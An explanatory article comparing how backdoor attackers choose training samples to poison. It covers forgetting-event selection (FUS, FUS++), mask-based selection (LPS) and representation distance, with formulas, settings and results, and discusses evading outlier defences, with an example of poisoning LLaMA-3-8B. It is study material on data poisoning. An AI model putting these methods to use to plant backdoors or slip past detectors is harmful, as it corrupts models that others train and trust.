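# How backdoor attackers choose which training samples to poison: forgetting events, learned masks and representation distance compared

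## What does it mean to choose which samples to poison?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, while the model works normally on ordinary inputs. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the chosen answer is called the target class. Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. The attacker alters a small part of the data on which somebody else will train a model, and ordinary training then teaches the model to link the trigger to the target class. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, attackers have this opportunity because collecting and labelling data is expensive, so people download free datasets or buy them from suppliers without verifying the contents.

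In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of a backdoor attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, to training photographs of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing the image for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of a normal detector's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition, using a pair of glasses as one of the triggers. With about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

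A selector is any rule for choosing which training samples to poison. The simplest selector is random choice, which Gu and colleagues used to pick images and most later attacks also use. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, chose samples deliberately instead, after finding that poisoned samples contribute unequally to the backdoor. Recent work on language models shows most clearly how much the choice can matter. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, planted three different backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and found that attack success ranged from 3% to 80% when they varied only the set of poisoned examples.

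### The attack, step by step

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify pictures containing the trigger as airplanes.

The attacker first designs a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner. The attacker then selects some pictures from the candidate pool, which is all the training samples the attacker could poison. In this example, the pool is the 45,000 pictures that don't show an airplane. The attacker adds the white square to each selected picture and changes its label to "airplane". Attacks that change labels like this are called dirty-label attacks. Clean-label attacks leave every label unchanged. According to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), this limits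 the attacker to samples that already belong to the target class.

After that, the attacker releases the data and has no control over the training. The victim picks a network, trains it on all the data and sees normal results on clean test pictures. Once the model is in use, the attacker gives it a picture of a frog with a white square in the corner, and the model classifies it as an airplane.

Choosing which samples to poison is a separate decision from designing the trigger, and a selection method can usually be added to an existing attack without changing the trigger. Selection methods differ in whether they use the trigger. Zhu and colleagues include it as an input to their selector, reasoning that samples that work well for one attack may do little for another. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, select samples using only the clean images, so the same selection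 can be used with several triggers.

Selectors also require an attacker who can read the candidate samples in order to rank them. Gu and colleagues imagined a victim who hands the whole training job to a malicious contractor, who can change anything, including the finished model's weights. A data-poisoning attacker can change only the data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who has seen neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training set, which rules out selectors. Yang and colleagues give their attacker the full clean training set. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, but also test an attacker who can alter only a subset of it, such as a contributor who controls only their own uploads.

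The attacker never has access to the victim's model, which does not yet exist when the attacker chooses the samples. Many selection methods therefore score the candidates with a surrogate model that the attacker trains. Zhu and colleagues, for example, choose samples with an 18-layer network and then measure the attack on a 34-layer one.

### BadNets and Blended

Nearly every comparison of selectors uses the same two triggers, one that changes a small spot in the picture and one that changes the whole picture. Yang and colleagues use both as their main tests because the earlier studies did and because they are different kinds of trigger.

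The BadNets trigger is a small patch. Gu and colleagues first tested it on handwritten digits, brightening one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, so testing the model on clean data would not have exposed the attack. At most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger did not receive the false label.

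The Blended trigger comes from Chen and colleagues and lays a faint second image over the entire picture:

x′ = λk + (1 − λ)x

Here x is the original picture, k is the trigger image (a cartoon of Hello Kitty, in one of their tests) and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger shows. Xia and colleagues use λ = 0.15, so a pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 40 becomes 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 200 = 176. Chen and colleagues point out that the attacker can vary λ, using a low value to hide the trigger in the training data and a higher value at the moment of attack to raise the chance of success.

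### What the experiments measure

Three numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set the attacker has poisoned. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the target class. Yang and colleagues count only inputs from other classes, because the model can classify target-class inputs correctly without the trigger having any effect. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and a visible drop in it would reveal the attack.

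Clean accuracy barely differs between selectors. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, Zhu and colleagues measured clean accuracies between 93.7% and 94.0% for all three selectors they compared. Poisoning so few images cannot do much harm to ordinary performance, whichever ones are chosen, so the selectors differ mainly in ASR.

Poisoning rates are not always directly comparable, because researchers build the poisoned set in two ways. Xia and colleagues add poisoned copies to the clean data and report a mixing ratio, the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. Zhu and colleagues replace the chosen originals, so the dataset stays the same size. The two measures are nearly equal (a mixing ratio of 1% is a poisoning rate of 0.99%), but under replacement the model no longer trains on the correctly labelled original as well as its poisoned version. Zhu and colleagues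 reran Xia's selector with replacement to make their comparison fair.

ASR figures from different papers are much harder to compare. With random selection and a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 62.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, while He and colleagues report 99.9% at 0.2%. The two teams trained different networks on different schedules, which evidently accounts for the gap. A selector's gain is therefore meaningful only when measured against random selection in the same experiment. Even then, it means little if random selection already succeeds almost every time, which is one reason researchers have moved to ever lower poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues, for example, poison 0.04% of CIFAR-10, or 20 images.

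### Selection as an optimisation problem

Xia and colleagues put the attacker's problem in formal terms. Write S for the set of chosen samples, B for the number that the attacker can afford, and f_S for the model that the victim ends up with after training on data in which S is poisoned. The attacker wants to

maximise ASR(f_S) over all sets S in the candidate pool with |S| = B,

subject to clean accuracy(f_S) ≥ ε,

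where ε is the lowest clean accuracy that will pass without suspicion. The formula is short, but f_S hides a second optimisation inside the first, because the model is itself the outcome of minimising a loss over the entire poisoned dataset. To learn the value of a single S, the attacker has to train a network from start to finish and then test it. The choice is also discrete. A sample is in the set or out of it, so there is no smooth slope to follow from a fair set towards a better one.

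Trying every set is infeasible. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately use a small case, choosing 9 examples from 900 candidates, but even this allows about 10²¹ sets. Only a few hundred training runs are practical.

The CIFAR-10 experiments are far larger. At a poisoning rate of 0.216%, 108 of the 50,000 pictures are poisoned, and Zhu and colleagues take 12 from each of the nine non-target classes. There are about 10³²⁸ ways to choose 108 pictures from the 45,000 in those classes. Requiring 12 per class reduces the number to about 10³²¹, which is still far too many to test.

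Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker could not determine exactly which set of samples is best, because the attack has to succeed on the victim's model and the attacker can measure success only on a surrogate. Training is also noisy. The 62.6% success rate that Zhu and colleagues report for random selection is a mean over three trials with a standard deviation of about five points, so a set that scores two or three points higher in one run may not be the better set.

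Most selectors get round all this by giving each candidate its own score and taking the top B. Some obtain the scores from a trial attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model on poisoned data and watches how the candidates fare; others score the clean samples directly. Muhamed and colleagues show what any such ranking leaves out. Let z_i be 1 if candidate i is in the set and 0 if not. The success of a set is then

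R(S) = c + Σ a_i z_i + Σ b_ij z_i z_j + …

with the second sum running over pairs. The term a_i is what candidate i contributes alone, and b_ij is what a pair adds or loses by appearing together. Two near-identical frogs might each score highly and yet teach the model little more than one of them would, which makes their b_ij negative. Two dissimilar pictures might reinforce each other. Ranking by individual score keeps the a_i and drops everything after them, and a more accurate estimate of a_i does nothing to bring the missing terms back. Yang and colleagues press the same complaint for very small budgets: with 20 places to fill, several near-duplicates are an expensive mistake. How large the pair terms are in practice is an empirical matter, and it probably varies with the dataset and the budget.

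### Three meanings of stealth

Papers on selection often justify it by stealth, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some researchers call an attack stealthy if it poisons few samples. Chen and colleagues wanted a number small enough for one insider on a data-collection team to slip in. Xia and colleagues count a lower mixing ratio at the same attack success rate as a gain in stealth. In this sense, a better selector is stealthier almost by definition, because it needs fewer poisoned samples to reach the same success rate.

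Others mean that the samples look normal to a person. Chen and colleagues list this as a separate goal from the number of samples. Whether a sample looks normal depends mostly on its trigger and label. A faint Blended image may pass unnoticed, but in a dirty-label attack, a frog labelled "airplane" looks odd with or without the trigger. A selector that doesn't change the trigger can make samples look only slightly more normal, by favouring pictures whose false label is less obvious.

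Attackers can also choose samples to evade statistical detection. A defender can run the training data through a trained network and examine each sample's representation, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final answer. He et al. plotted these representations for the BadNets and Blended attacks with randomly chosen samples. Most of the poisoned samples formed a cluster separate from the clean samples of the target class. Defences such as Spectral Signatures look for such outliers and delete them.

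A poisoned image can look normal to a person and still be detectable by statistical methods. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks on four image datasets left in the images, in the network's internal representations and in its weights. BadNets and Blended changed the images modestly but left large traces in the representations and weights, and no family of attacks left only small traces in all three. Attacks with invisible triggers can stand out even more in the internal representations than BadNets or Blended do, according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025).

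Researchers disagree about how to score this kind of stealth. He and colleagues judge it in their experiments by how much ASR survives a defence. Tajalli and colleagues object that defences are incomplete and keep changing, so an attack that evades one may still be easy for the next to detect. They also warn that an attack can look stealthy simply because it failed, since a model that never learned the backdoor has little trace of it to detect. This applies directly to selectors, and it means a stealth figure is of little use without the ASR and the name of the test.

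A selector can reduce the number of poisoned samples while making each one easier to detect statistically. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a typical frog and labels it an airplane. Nothing about the frog suggests an airplane, so the network can fit the false label only by relying on the trigger, which makes the backdoor strong. But the picture is also far from real airplanes in the network's internal representation, so an outlier test there is more likely to flag it. A bird against an open sky looks more like an airplane, so it contributes less to the backdoor but is harder to detect.

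He and colleagues derive this trade-off in a simplified setting. They model the two classes as discs of radius r, with the target class centred at the origin, and poison a single sample, which lands at the point x̃ once it carries the trigger. Their outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a class relative to the spread of that class. With many training samples, the score approaches 4‖x̃‖²/r², so a poisoned sample at a distance of 3r scores 36 and one at 1.5r scores 9. Moving x̃ closer to the centre of its original class raises this score, but also raises ASR when there is no defence. If the sample remains inside its original class even with the trigger, however, the classifier treats it as noise and does not learn the backdoor.

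An example with one poisoned point and two discs cannot show how real selectors behave, and the measured effect is milder than the geometry suggests. He and colleagues compared random choice with the selector of Xia and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With the Blended trigger and no defence, deliberate selection raised ASR from 89.7% to 93.1%. After Spectral Signatures removed the samples it flagged, ASR was 43.7% for random choice and 42.6% for deliberate selection. That difference is within the margin of error, so the advantage disappeared but did not clearly reverse. With BadNets, deliberate selection stayed ahead, at 4.7% against 0.5%, but both attacks failed. Both selectors also poisoned the same number of samples, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of using the better selector to poison fewer pictures, which would leave fewer outliers to find.

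## How does selection by forgetting events work?

Xia and colleagues' selector, the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), favours poisoned samples that a network learns during training and later gets wrong. This measure comes from research on ordinary training without an attacker.

### Counting forgetting events

A network trained on one task and then another tends to forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for the same effect within a single task. Each time a training example came up, they recorded whether the network classified it correctly. A forgetting event is a change from correct to incorrect between two successive checks. Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so their count is a lower bound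 on the true number.

On CIFAR-10, 15,628 pictures (31.3% of the training set) had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. These tended to be clear and have an obvious subject, while the most forgotten pictures were ambiguous or unusual. When Toneva and colleagues removed the least forgotten pictures first, they could discard 30% of the training set and still train a network to about the same accuracy, whereas removing pictures at random lowered accuracy quickly. They compare forgettable examples to support vectors, the few points near the border between two classes that determine where some simpler classifiers draw it.

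However, some of the most forgotten pictures seemed to harm the network. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the pictures random labels, the network forgot the mislabelled ones most often. A dirty-label poisoned sample also has a false label, but its trigger makes that label predictable, so a network can learn it easily.

Xia and colleagues applied the count to poisoned samples. Once the poison is in the dataset, they reasoned, training proceeds as usual, so the hard samples should again matter most. For a poisoned sample, "correct" means that the model assigns it to the target class. Let c_s be 1 if the model does so at check s and 0 if it does not. Over E checks, the number of forgetting events is

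F = Σ 1[c_s = 1 and c_{s+1} = 0], summed over s = 1, …, E − 1,

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition inside it holds and as 0 otherwise. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, a longer study from the same group, make one check per epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to three frog pictures, labels them "airplane" and follows them through ten checks:

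| Picture | Assigned to "airplane" at checks 1 to 10? | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|
| Frog A | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Frog B | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 | 2 |
| Frog C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The model forgets frog B after check 3 and again after check 5. The failure at check 7 doesn't count as another forgetting event, because the model must relearn a picture before it can forget it again. The model never learned frog C, yet frog C scores the same as frog A. Toneva and colleagues avoided this by ranking never-learned examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. Xia and colleagues' formula puts such samples at the bottom of the ranking, among the easiest.

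### Do forgettable samples matter more to the backdoor?

Xia and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 at a mixing ratio of 0.05, or 2,500 poisoned images, and trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images (roughly 1,650), forgot 17.0% once (roughly 425) and forgot 16.9% at least twice (roughly 420).

They then removed growing shares of the poisoned samples and measured the backdoor's ASR. Removing samples at random lowered ASR from the start, but when they removed the least forgotten samples first, they could drop 40% with almost no loss in ASR. ASR began to fall somewhere between 40% and 60% removal, and fell rapidly once they reached the samples with forgetting events.

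The fall between 40% and 60% is a problem for the method because every sample removed in that range had a count of zero. Either some zero-count samples help the backdoor, or too few samples remained. In either case, an attacker cannot use the count to decide which zero-count samples to keep.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 13-layer version of the network and averaged five runs. About 62% of the poisoned samples had no forgetting events. Removing the most forgotten samples first weakened the backdoor more than removing the same number at random or starting with the least forgotten. This is better evidence that the count of forgetting events measures something useful. Later studies dispute whether forgettable samples help in general.

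### Why FUS works in rounds

An obvious way to use the count is to poison every candidate, train one network and keep the most forgotten samples. Xia and colleagues tested this idea by raising the mixing ratio from 0.05 to 0.5. The number of never-forgotten samples grew, but the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same. If about 420 samples are forgotten more than once in both cases, they make up 17% of 2,500 poisoned pictures but less than 2% of 25,000.

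Their explanation is that, with thousands of examples of the trigger, the network learns it so quickly and firmly that nearly every poisoned sample becomes easy to learn and the differences between samples disappear. A count from such a run also doesn't reflect the real attack, which will use only a few hundred poisoned pictures.

Li and colleagues describe a dilemma for any attacker who trains once on an enlarged trial set and keeps the best samples. A trial set only slightly larger than the poisoning budget leaves out most of the candidate pool, while a very large one distorts the scores.

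FUS keeps the trial set at the size of the final attack and changes its members from round to round:

1. Draw the required number of samples at random from the candidate pool and poison them.
2. Train a surrogate model from scratch on the clean data and these poisoned samples, counting forgetting events for each poisoned sample.
3. Discard a fixed share, the filter ratio α, of the poisoned samples, starting with those that have the fewest events.
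4. Fill the empty places with new random draws from the candidate pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and return the resulting set.

Xia and colleagues normally set α to 0.5 and N to 10. Suppose the attacker wants 500 poisoned pictures. In the first round, the attacker scores 500, discards 250 and draws 250 more. Each later round adds at most 250 pictures that have not been scored before, while the survivors get a new count alongside their new companions. After ten rounds, the attacker has scored at most

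500 + 9 × 250 = 2,750 pictures.

Xia and colleagues define the candidate pool as all 50,000 training pictures, including those already in the target class, so the search covers at most 5.5% of the pool. The figure may be slightly lower because a random draw can repeat a picture that an earlier round discarded.

The printed algorithm ends by refilling the set, so the last 250 pictures enter after the final training run and never receive a score. If the released code follows the printed algorithm, half of the set that FUS returns is a random sample.

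### The filter ratio

Xia and colleagues varied α while keeping the rest of the method the same. These are some of their ASR results on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16:

| Filter ratio α | Mixing ratio 0.01 | Mixing ratio 0.02 | Mixing ratio 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.7 | 91.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | 88.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
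| 1.0 | 87.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

Middle values of α work best. Xia and colleagues explain that a small α renews the set too slowly, while a large one prevents the search from settling. The unscored refill may also contribute to the poor results at high α. At α = 1, the printed algorithm discards the whole set in every round and returns a purely random one, regardless of earlier training. At α = 0.9, it returns 450 random pictures out of 500, and ASR is only 0.6 points higher than at α = 1.

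A later change to FUS gives a rough idea of how much the refill affects ASR. Li and colleagues reduced α in equal steps during the search, ending at 0.1, so that the last refill replaces only a tenth of the set. Across 16 combinations of network and training settings, with 15 rounds of search, mean ASR was 92.3% with this shrinking α, 92.1% with α fixed at 0.3 and 91.6% with α fixed at 0.5. A faster, exponential decline that also ended at 0.1 gave 91.6%, the same as α fixed at 0.5. The size of the last refill therefore seems to change mean ASR by less than a percentage point, if at all.

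### How many poisoned samples FUS saves

For their main comparison, Xia and colleagues used the Blended trigger and tested two situations. In the white-box test, the attacker knows the victim's network design and training settings and uses the same ones to select samples. At equal mixing ratios, FUS raised ASR on CIFAR-10 by about two to five percentage points over random choice. By interpolating between the measured points, they estimated that FUS needs 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples to reach the same ASR. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of a larger photograph collection, the reduction was 26% to 32%.

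In the black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the victim's settings. Xia and colleagues selected samples with VGG-16 and trained four networks on them, using two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights) and several batch sizes and learning rates. The gain was one to six points on CIFAR-10, equivalent to using 14% to 59% fewer samples. On ImageNet-10, the gain was equivalent to using 9% to 49% fewer samples.

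Such transfer is plausible because Toneva and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, largely the same pictures were unforgettable for a small network and a much deeper one. However, the victims in the black-box test were fairly similar. All four networks came from two related families of image classifier, and every victim trained on the same clean pictures that the attacker had searched.

The reduction in poisoned samples looks larger than the gain in ASR because ASR flattens out as it nears 100%. With α at 0.5, raising the mixing ratio from 0.025 to 0.035 adds 40% more poisoned samples but raises ASR only from 98.5% to 99.1%. When ASR rises this slowly, a selector that raises it by a percentage point or two can have the same effect as adding a large number of samples.

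Xia and colleagues compared the best of three FUS runs with the best of 30 random selections, to equalise computing time, because one FUS search takes ten training runs. This design favours random choice, since the best of 30 attempts will usually beat the best of three from the same distribution. In a separate test with "airplane" as the target class, ten random sets had a mean ASR of 95.4% and a best of 96.3%, so even the best of ten was about one percentage point above the mean. FUS still won, so its advantage doesn't come only from trying many sets.

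A best run is a poor guide to what an attacker should expect, because part of its success may be luck that will not recur when the victim trains a model. The averages in Li and colleagues' study are more informative. At a mixing ratio of 0.01, random choice averaged 87.1% over the 16 combinations of settings, and their version of FUS with the shrinking filter ratio averaged 92.3%.

### What the selected samples have in common

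FUS tends to pick pictures from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", the most common original class was "automobile", which made up 18.8% of the selected pictures, according to Li and colleagues. An even split would give 10%.

The method's benefit comes from the particular pictures it selects, so an attacker could not match it by skipping the search and taking more automobiles. Both studies tested this by drawing random samples with the same mixture of classes as the FUS selection, which made almost no difference compared with ordinary random choice. For the target "truck", Li and colleagues measured 84.0% for ordinary random choice, 83.7% for random choice with the matched mixture and 90.8% for FUS.

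Whether a poisoned sample is forgettable depends on the trigger as well as the picture, so an attacker who changes the trigger may have to repeat the search. Li and colleagues searched with one trigger and attacked with another. Samples chosen with a Hello Kitty image also worked well with other triggers, but samples chosen with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not.

### Where the method is weak

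The search is local, and it covers fewer candidates when the attacker's budget is smaller. For B poisoned samples, FUS scores at most B × (1 + α(N − 1)) candidates, or 5.5 × B with the usual settings. Yang and colleagues use a budget of 20 pictures, so FUS scores at most 110 of 50,000 candidates. More rounds would widen the search, but when Xia and colleagues ran 20 rounds and averaged ten searches, ASR rose more slowly after about the tenth round.

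Forgetting counts are also coarse, because they are whole numbers and most are zero. If a set of 500 had the same proportions as the first experiment, about 330 samples would have no forgetting events, and the filter would discard 250 of them and keep the other 80 by chance. The share of zeros is probably lower in a smaller set, and it should fall further as forgettable samples accumulate over the rounds. The printed algorithm has no rule for ties, while Toneva and colleagues broke theirs at random.

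Li and colleagues also tried a finer measure, the model's final confidence that a poisoned sample belongs to the target class. With the same shrinking filter ratio, mean ASR was 91.0% for confidence, 92.3% for forgetting events and 87.1% for random choice. They attribute the advantage of forgetting events over confidence to the former reflecting the whole course of training and the latter only its end. Confidence still achieved three-quarters of the gain over random choice, so much of FUS's improvement doesn't depend on counting forgetting events in particular.

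Training noise also affects the counts. When Toneva and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the counts from two runs had an average correlation of 0.892. Totals over five runs were steadier, with a correlation of 0.976 between two groups of five. FUS uses a single run in each round, and averaging five would make the search take five times as much compute.

Toneva and colleagues also estimated how often forgetting happens by chance, using shuffled updates in place of the network's real ones. Most pictures averaged less than one chance event, and none averaged more than two. They judged this too little to explain their ranking of clean pictures. The counts for poisoned samples are closer to this chance level, since 83.1% of those in Xia and colleagues' experiment were forgotten once or never. The comparison is only suggestive, because Xia and colleagues trained for 60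 epochs rather than 200, which left less time for chance events.

Ten rounds of 60 epochs add up to 600 epochs of training before the attacker releases any data, and the attacker must start each round from scratch. *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced selection by representation distance, criticises forgetting-based selection as very time-consuming for this reason.

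### FUS++

Li and colleagues designed FUS++ to reduce that computation. It removes unpromising candidates before counting forgetting events, using the curvature of the loss, which takes less computation to measure. The loss measures how wrong a model's prediction is. Changing a picture's pixels changes the loss, and curvature describes how sharply the slope of the loss varies as the pixels change.

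The full curvature at a picture x is a matrix H of second derivatives, with one row and one column for every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so H has more than nine million entries. A standard shortcut avoids computing it. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z whose entries are +1 or −1, and for a small step h,

Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h,

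where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. Li and colleagues replace the random vector with the trigger k and set h to 1, which gives the score

γ(x) = ‖∇L(x + k) − ∇L(x)‖.

This takes only two passes through the network for each picture. With a full-sized step in one chosen direction, γ measures how much the slope changes between the clean picture and the same picture with the trigger, so it isn't really an estimate of curvature at a point. A low value means that the loss is smooth between the two pictures.

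The 500 samples that FUS selected had clearly lower γ than 500 random ones. Earlier research on ordinary training linked low curvature to clean, centred pictures that are typical of their class. If the same holds for γ, these samples may be forgettable once poisoned because a network easily recognises a typical frog as a frog, and so has trouble continuing to classify it as an airplane. The preference for classes that resemble the target fits this explanation less well.

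Low γ was not enough by itself. Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 500 pictures, averaging five runs of each:

- The 500 with the lowest γ did worse than random choice.
- The 500 with the highest γ did worse still.
- A random 500 from the 5,000 with the lowest γ did better than both random choice and FUS.

They attribute this to diversity. The pictures at the very bottom of the ranking are too similar, and drawing at random from a wider group restores some variety. Muhamed and colleagues use pair terms to describe the same problem, where samples that score well individually add little to one another.

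FUS++ builds on the last of these results. In its first round, the attacker trains a model on a random poisoned set, calculates γ for every training picture and keeps those with the lowest γ, ten times as many as the budget allows. With a budget of 500, the attacker keeps 5,000 pictures and then draws 500 of them at random. Any later rounds filter by forgetting events, as in FUS. Li and colleagues found that two rounds were enough and that further rounds slightly lowered ASR.

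With only two rounds, forgetting events have little effect on which samples are chosen. Li and colleagues use a shrinking filter ratio, α = 0.5 − 0.4 × n/N in round n of N, which gives 0.1 in the second and last round. The filter then replaces 50 of the 500 samples with random draws that have not been scored. The printed settings therefore imply that FUS++ selects almost entirely by curvature, although it is presented as a combination of curvature and forgetting events.

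The main advantage of FUS++ over FUS was speed. On CIFAR-10, at a mixing ratio of 0.01, both had a mean ASR of 92.3% over the 16 combinations of settings, but FUS++ used two rounds and FUS used 15. FUS++ did better in nine combinations and worse in seven. Li and colleagues ran both searches with a VGG network, and FUS++ did better in seven of the eight tests on ResNets but in only two of the eight on VGG networks.

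They report that FUS++ needed 50% to 65% fewer poisoned samples than random choice in white-box tests on three image datasets, and about 20% to 60% fewer in black-box tests. The white-box range looks better than the 25% to 53% that Xia and colleagues reported for FUS, but the studies used different networks, so the equal averages compare the two methods more fairly.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that FUS++ is less effective when few samples are poisoned and the victim's optimiser settings differ from the attacker's. In one such case, with a VGG-16 network trained using the Adam optimiser, FUS++ reached 89.1%, while random selection reached 89.6%.

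Li and colleagues also tested attackers who could search only part of the training data. FUS++ averaged 92.1% with half of the data and 90.6% with a third, compared with 90.7% and 89.5% for FUS. With a quarter, FUS++ averaged about 88%, below FUS at 89.7% but above random choice at 87.1%. A likely reason FUS++ loses its advantage over FUS is that the curvature filter becomes less selective. The filter keeps 5,000 pictures, which removes 90% of the candidates when there are 50,000 but only 60% when there are 12,500.

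## How does mask-based selection work?

FUS scores only the samples it draws, which are a small part of the candidate pool when the budget is small. Zhu and colleagues designed Learnable Poisoning sample Selection (LPS) to score every candidate in every round. The attacker trains one surrogate model and, after each pass through the data, re-ranks the whole pool and keeps the highest-ranked samples. The attacker then poisons the set chosen after the last pass.

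### The poisoning mask

LPS records the attacker's choice in a poisoning mask, a vector m with one entry per training sample. The entry m_i is 1 if the attacker poisons sample i and 0 if not. For CIFAR-10, the mask has 50,000 entries, and at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, 108 of them are 1. In other backdoor research, "mask" can mean the pixels where the trigger goes in an image, but the poisoning mask has no effect on the trigger.

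With the mask, the training loss can include the choice of samples:

L(θ, m) = (1/N) Σ [(1 − m_i) · ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + m_i · ℓ(f_θ(x̃_i), y_t)]

N is the number of training samples, and θ is the model's weights. The clean picture x_i has the true label y_i, x̃_i is the same picture with the trigger, and y_t is the target class. The loss on a single sample is ℓ, usually cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the model gives probability p to the label in the data. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

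Only one of the two terms counts for each sample. If m_i is 0, the model trains on a frog labelled "frog". If m_i is 1, a copy with the trigger and the label "airplane" replaces that frog in the data. For any fixed mask, this is the ordinary loss that the victim minimises on the poisoned dataset. Writing the loss this way doesn't change the attack, but it lets the attacker optimise the mask.

### Choosing samples that are hard to learn

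LPS sets up the following problem:

min over θ, max over m, of L(θ, m),

where m must satisfy some constraints on how many samples come from each class. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker sets the mask to raise it.

Mask-based selection picks samples that make the backdoor harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that a backdoor learned from hard samples carries over to easy ones. A model that has learned to label a clear image of a frog as an airplane when the trigger is present responds strongly to the trigger, so the trigger should easily change its label for a bird against an open sky. A model trained only on such birds might respond too weakly for the trigger to change its label for a clear image of a frog.

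Choosing samples that raise a fixed model's loss could pick ones that no model would learn. LPS therefore alternates between selecting samples and training the surrogate on them, to check that a model can learn the backdoor from those samples. Zhu and colleagues expect this alternation to also make the selection less specific to the surrogate.

The min-max problem in LPS uses the training loss instead of ASR, and LPS needs one short training run rather than many complete ones. Only the hypothesis about hard samples connects the training loss to ASR, so the case for LPS depends on its attack success in experiments.

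### How LPS updates the mask

The attacker alternates between the model and the mask:

1. Start with a random mask and a surrogate with random weights.
2. Train the surrogate for one epoch on the dataset that the mask defines.
3. Score every candidate with the surrogate and set a new mask.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 15 rounds, then return the last mask.

The surrogate keeps its weights between rounds, so the search takes 15 epochs, compared with 600 for FUS. The surrogate also scores every sample in the final mask, whereas the FUS algorithm, as printed, ends by refilling its selection with random samples.

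Although the method is called "learnable", step 3 is a sort. Write a_i for the loss of the clean picture on its true label and b_i for the loss of the triggered picture on the target label. Each sample then contributes

(1 − m_i) a_i + m_i b_i = a_i + m_i (b_i − a_i).

The sum of the a_i is the same for every mask. To maximise the total, the attacker needs only the samples with the largest values of

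s_i = b_i − a_i.

The constraints fix how many samples come from each class, so the attacker can solve the problem one class at a time. For each non-target class, the attacker ranks the samples by s_i and takes the required number from the top. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, the attacker takes the top 12 of 5,000 images in each of the nine non-target classes. Given the surrogate's current weights, no other permitted mask has a higher loss.

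Suppose two frog pictures compete for one place:

| Picture | Loss with trigger, on "airplane" | Loss without trigger, on "frog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Frog B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The method selects frog A, although frog B has the higher loss with the trigger. Poisoning frog B would add a loss of 2.5 but remove a clean picture that contributes a loss of 1.0. With cross-entropy, the score is the logarithm of a ratio: the model's probability that the clean picture is a frog, divided by its probability that the triggered picture is an airplane. The ratio is about 0.90 to 0.14 for frog A and about 0.37 to 0.08 for frog B.

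LPS therefore favours pictures that the model classifies confidently when they are clean. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Zhu and colleagues observed that LPS chose pictures with distinctive, easily remembered patterns. They concluded that LPS tends to choose pictures with higher clean confidence than FUS does. They also interpret a histogram of forgetting events as showing that LPS favours poisoned samples that the network rarely forgets, which is the opposite of the idea behind FUS.

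Subtracting the clean loss affects ambiguous pictures most. It lowers the score by 0.01 for a clean picture that the model classifies with 99% confidence and by 0.1 for one at 90%, so the loss with the trigger mostly determines the ranking among pictures the model classifies confidently. A picture mislabelled in the original dataset would usually have a high clean loss and therefore a lower score, which makes LPS less likely to choose samples that are hard only because their labels are wrong.

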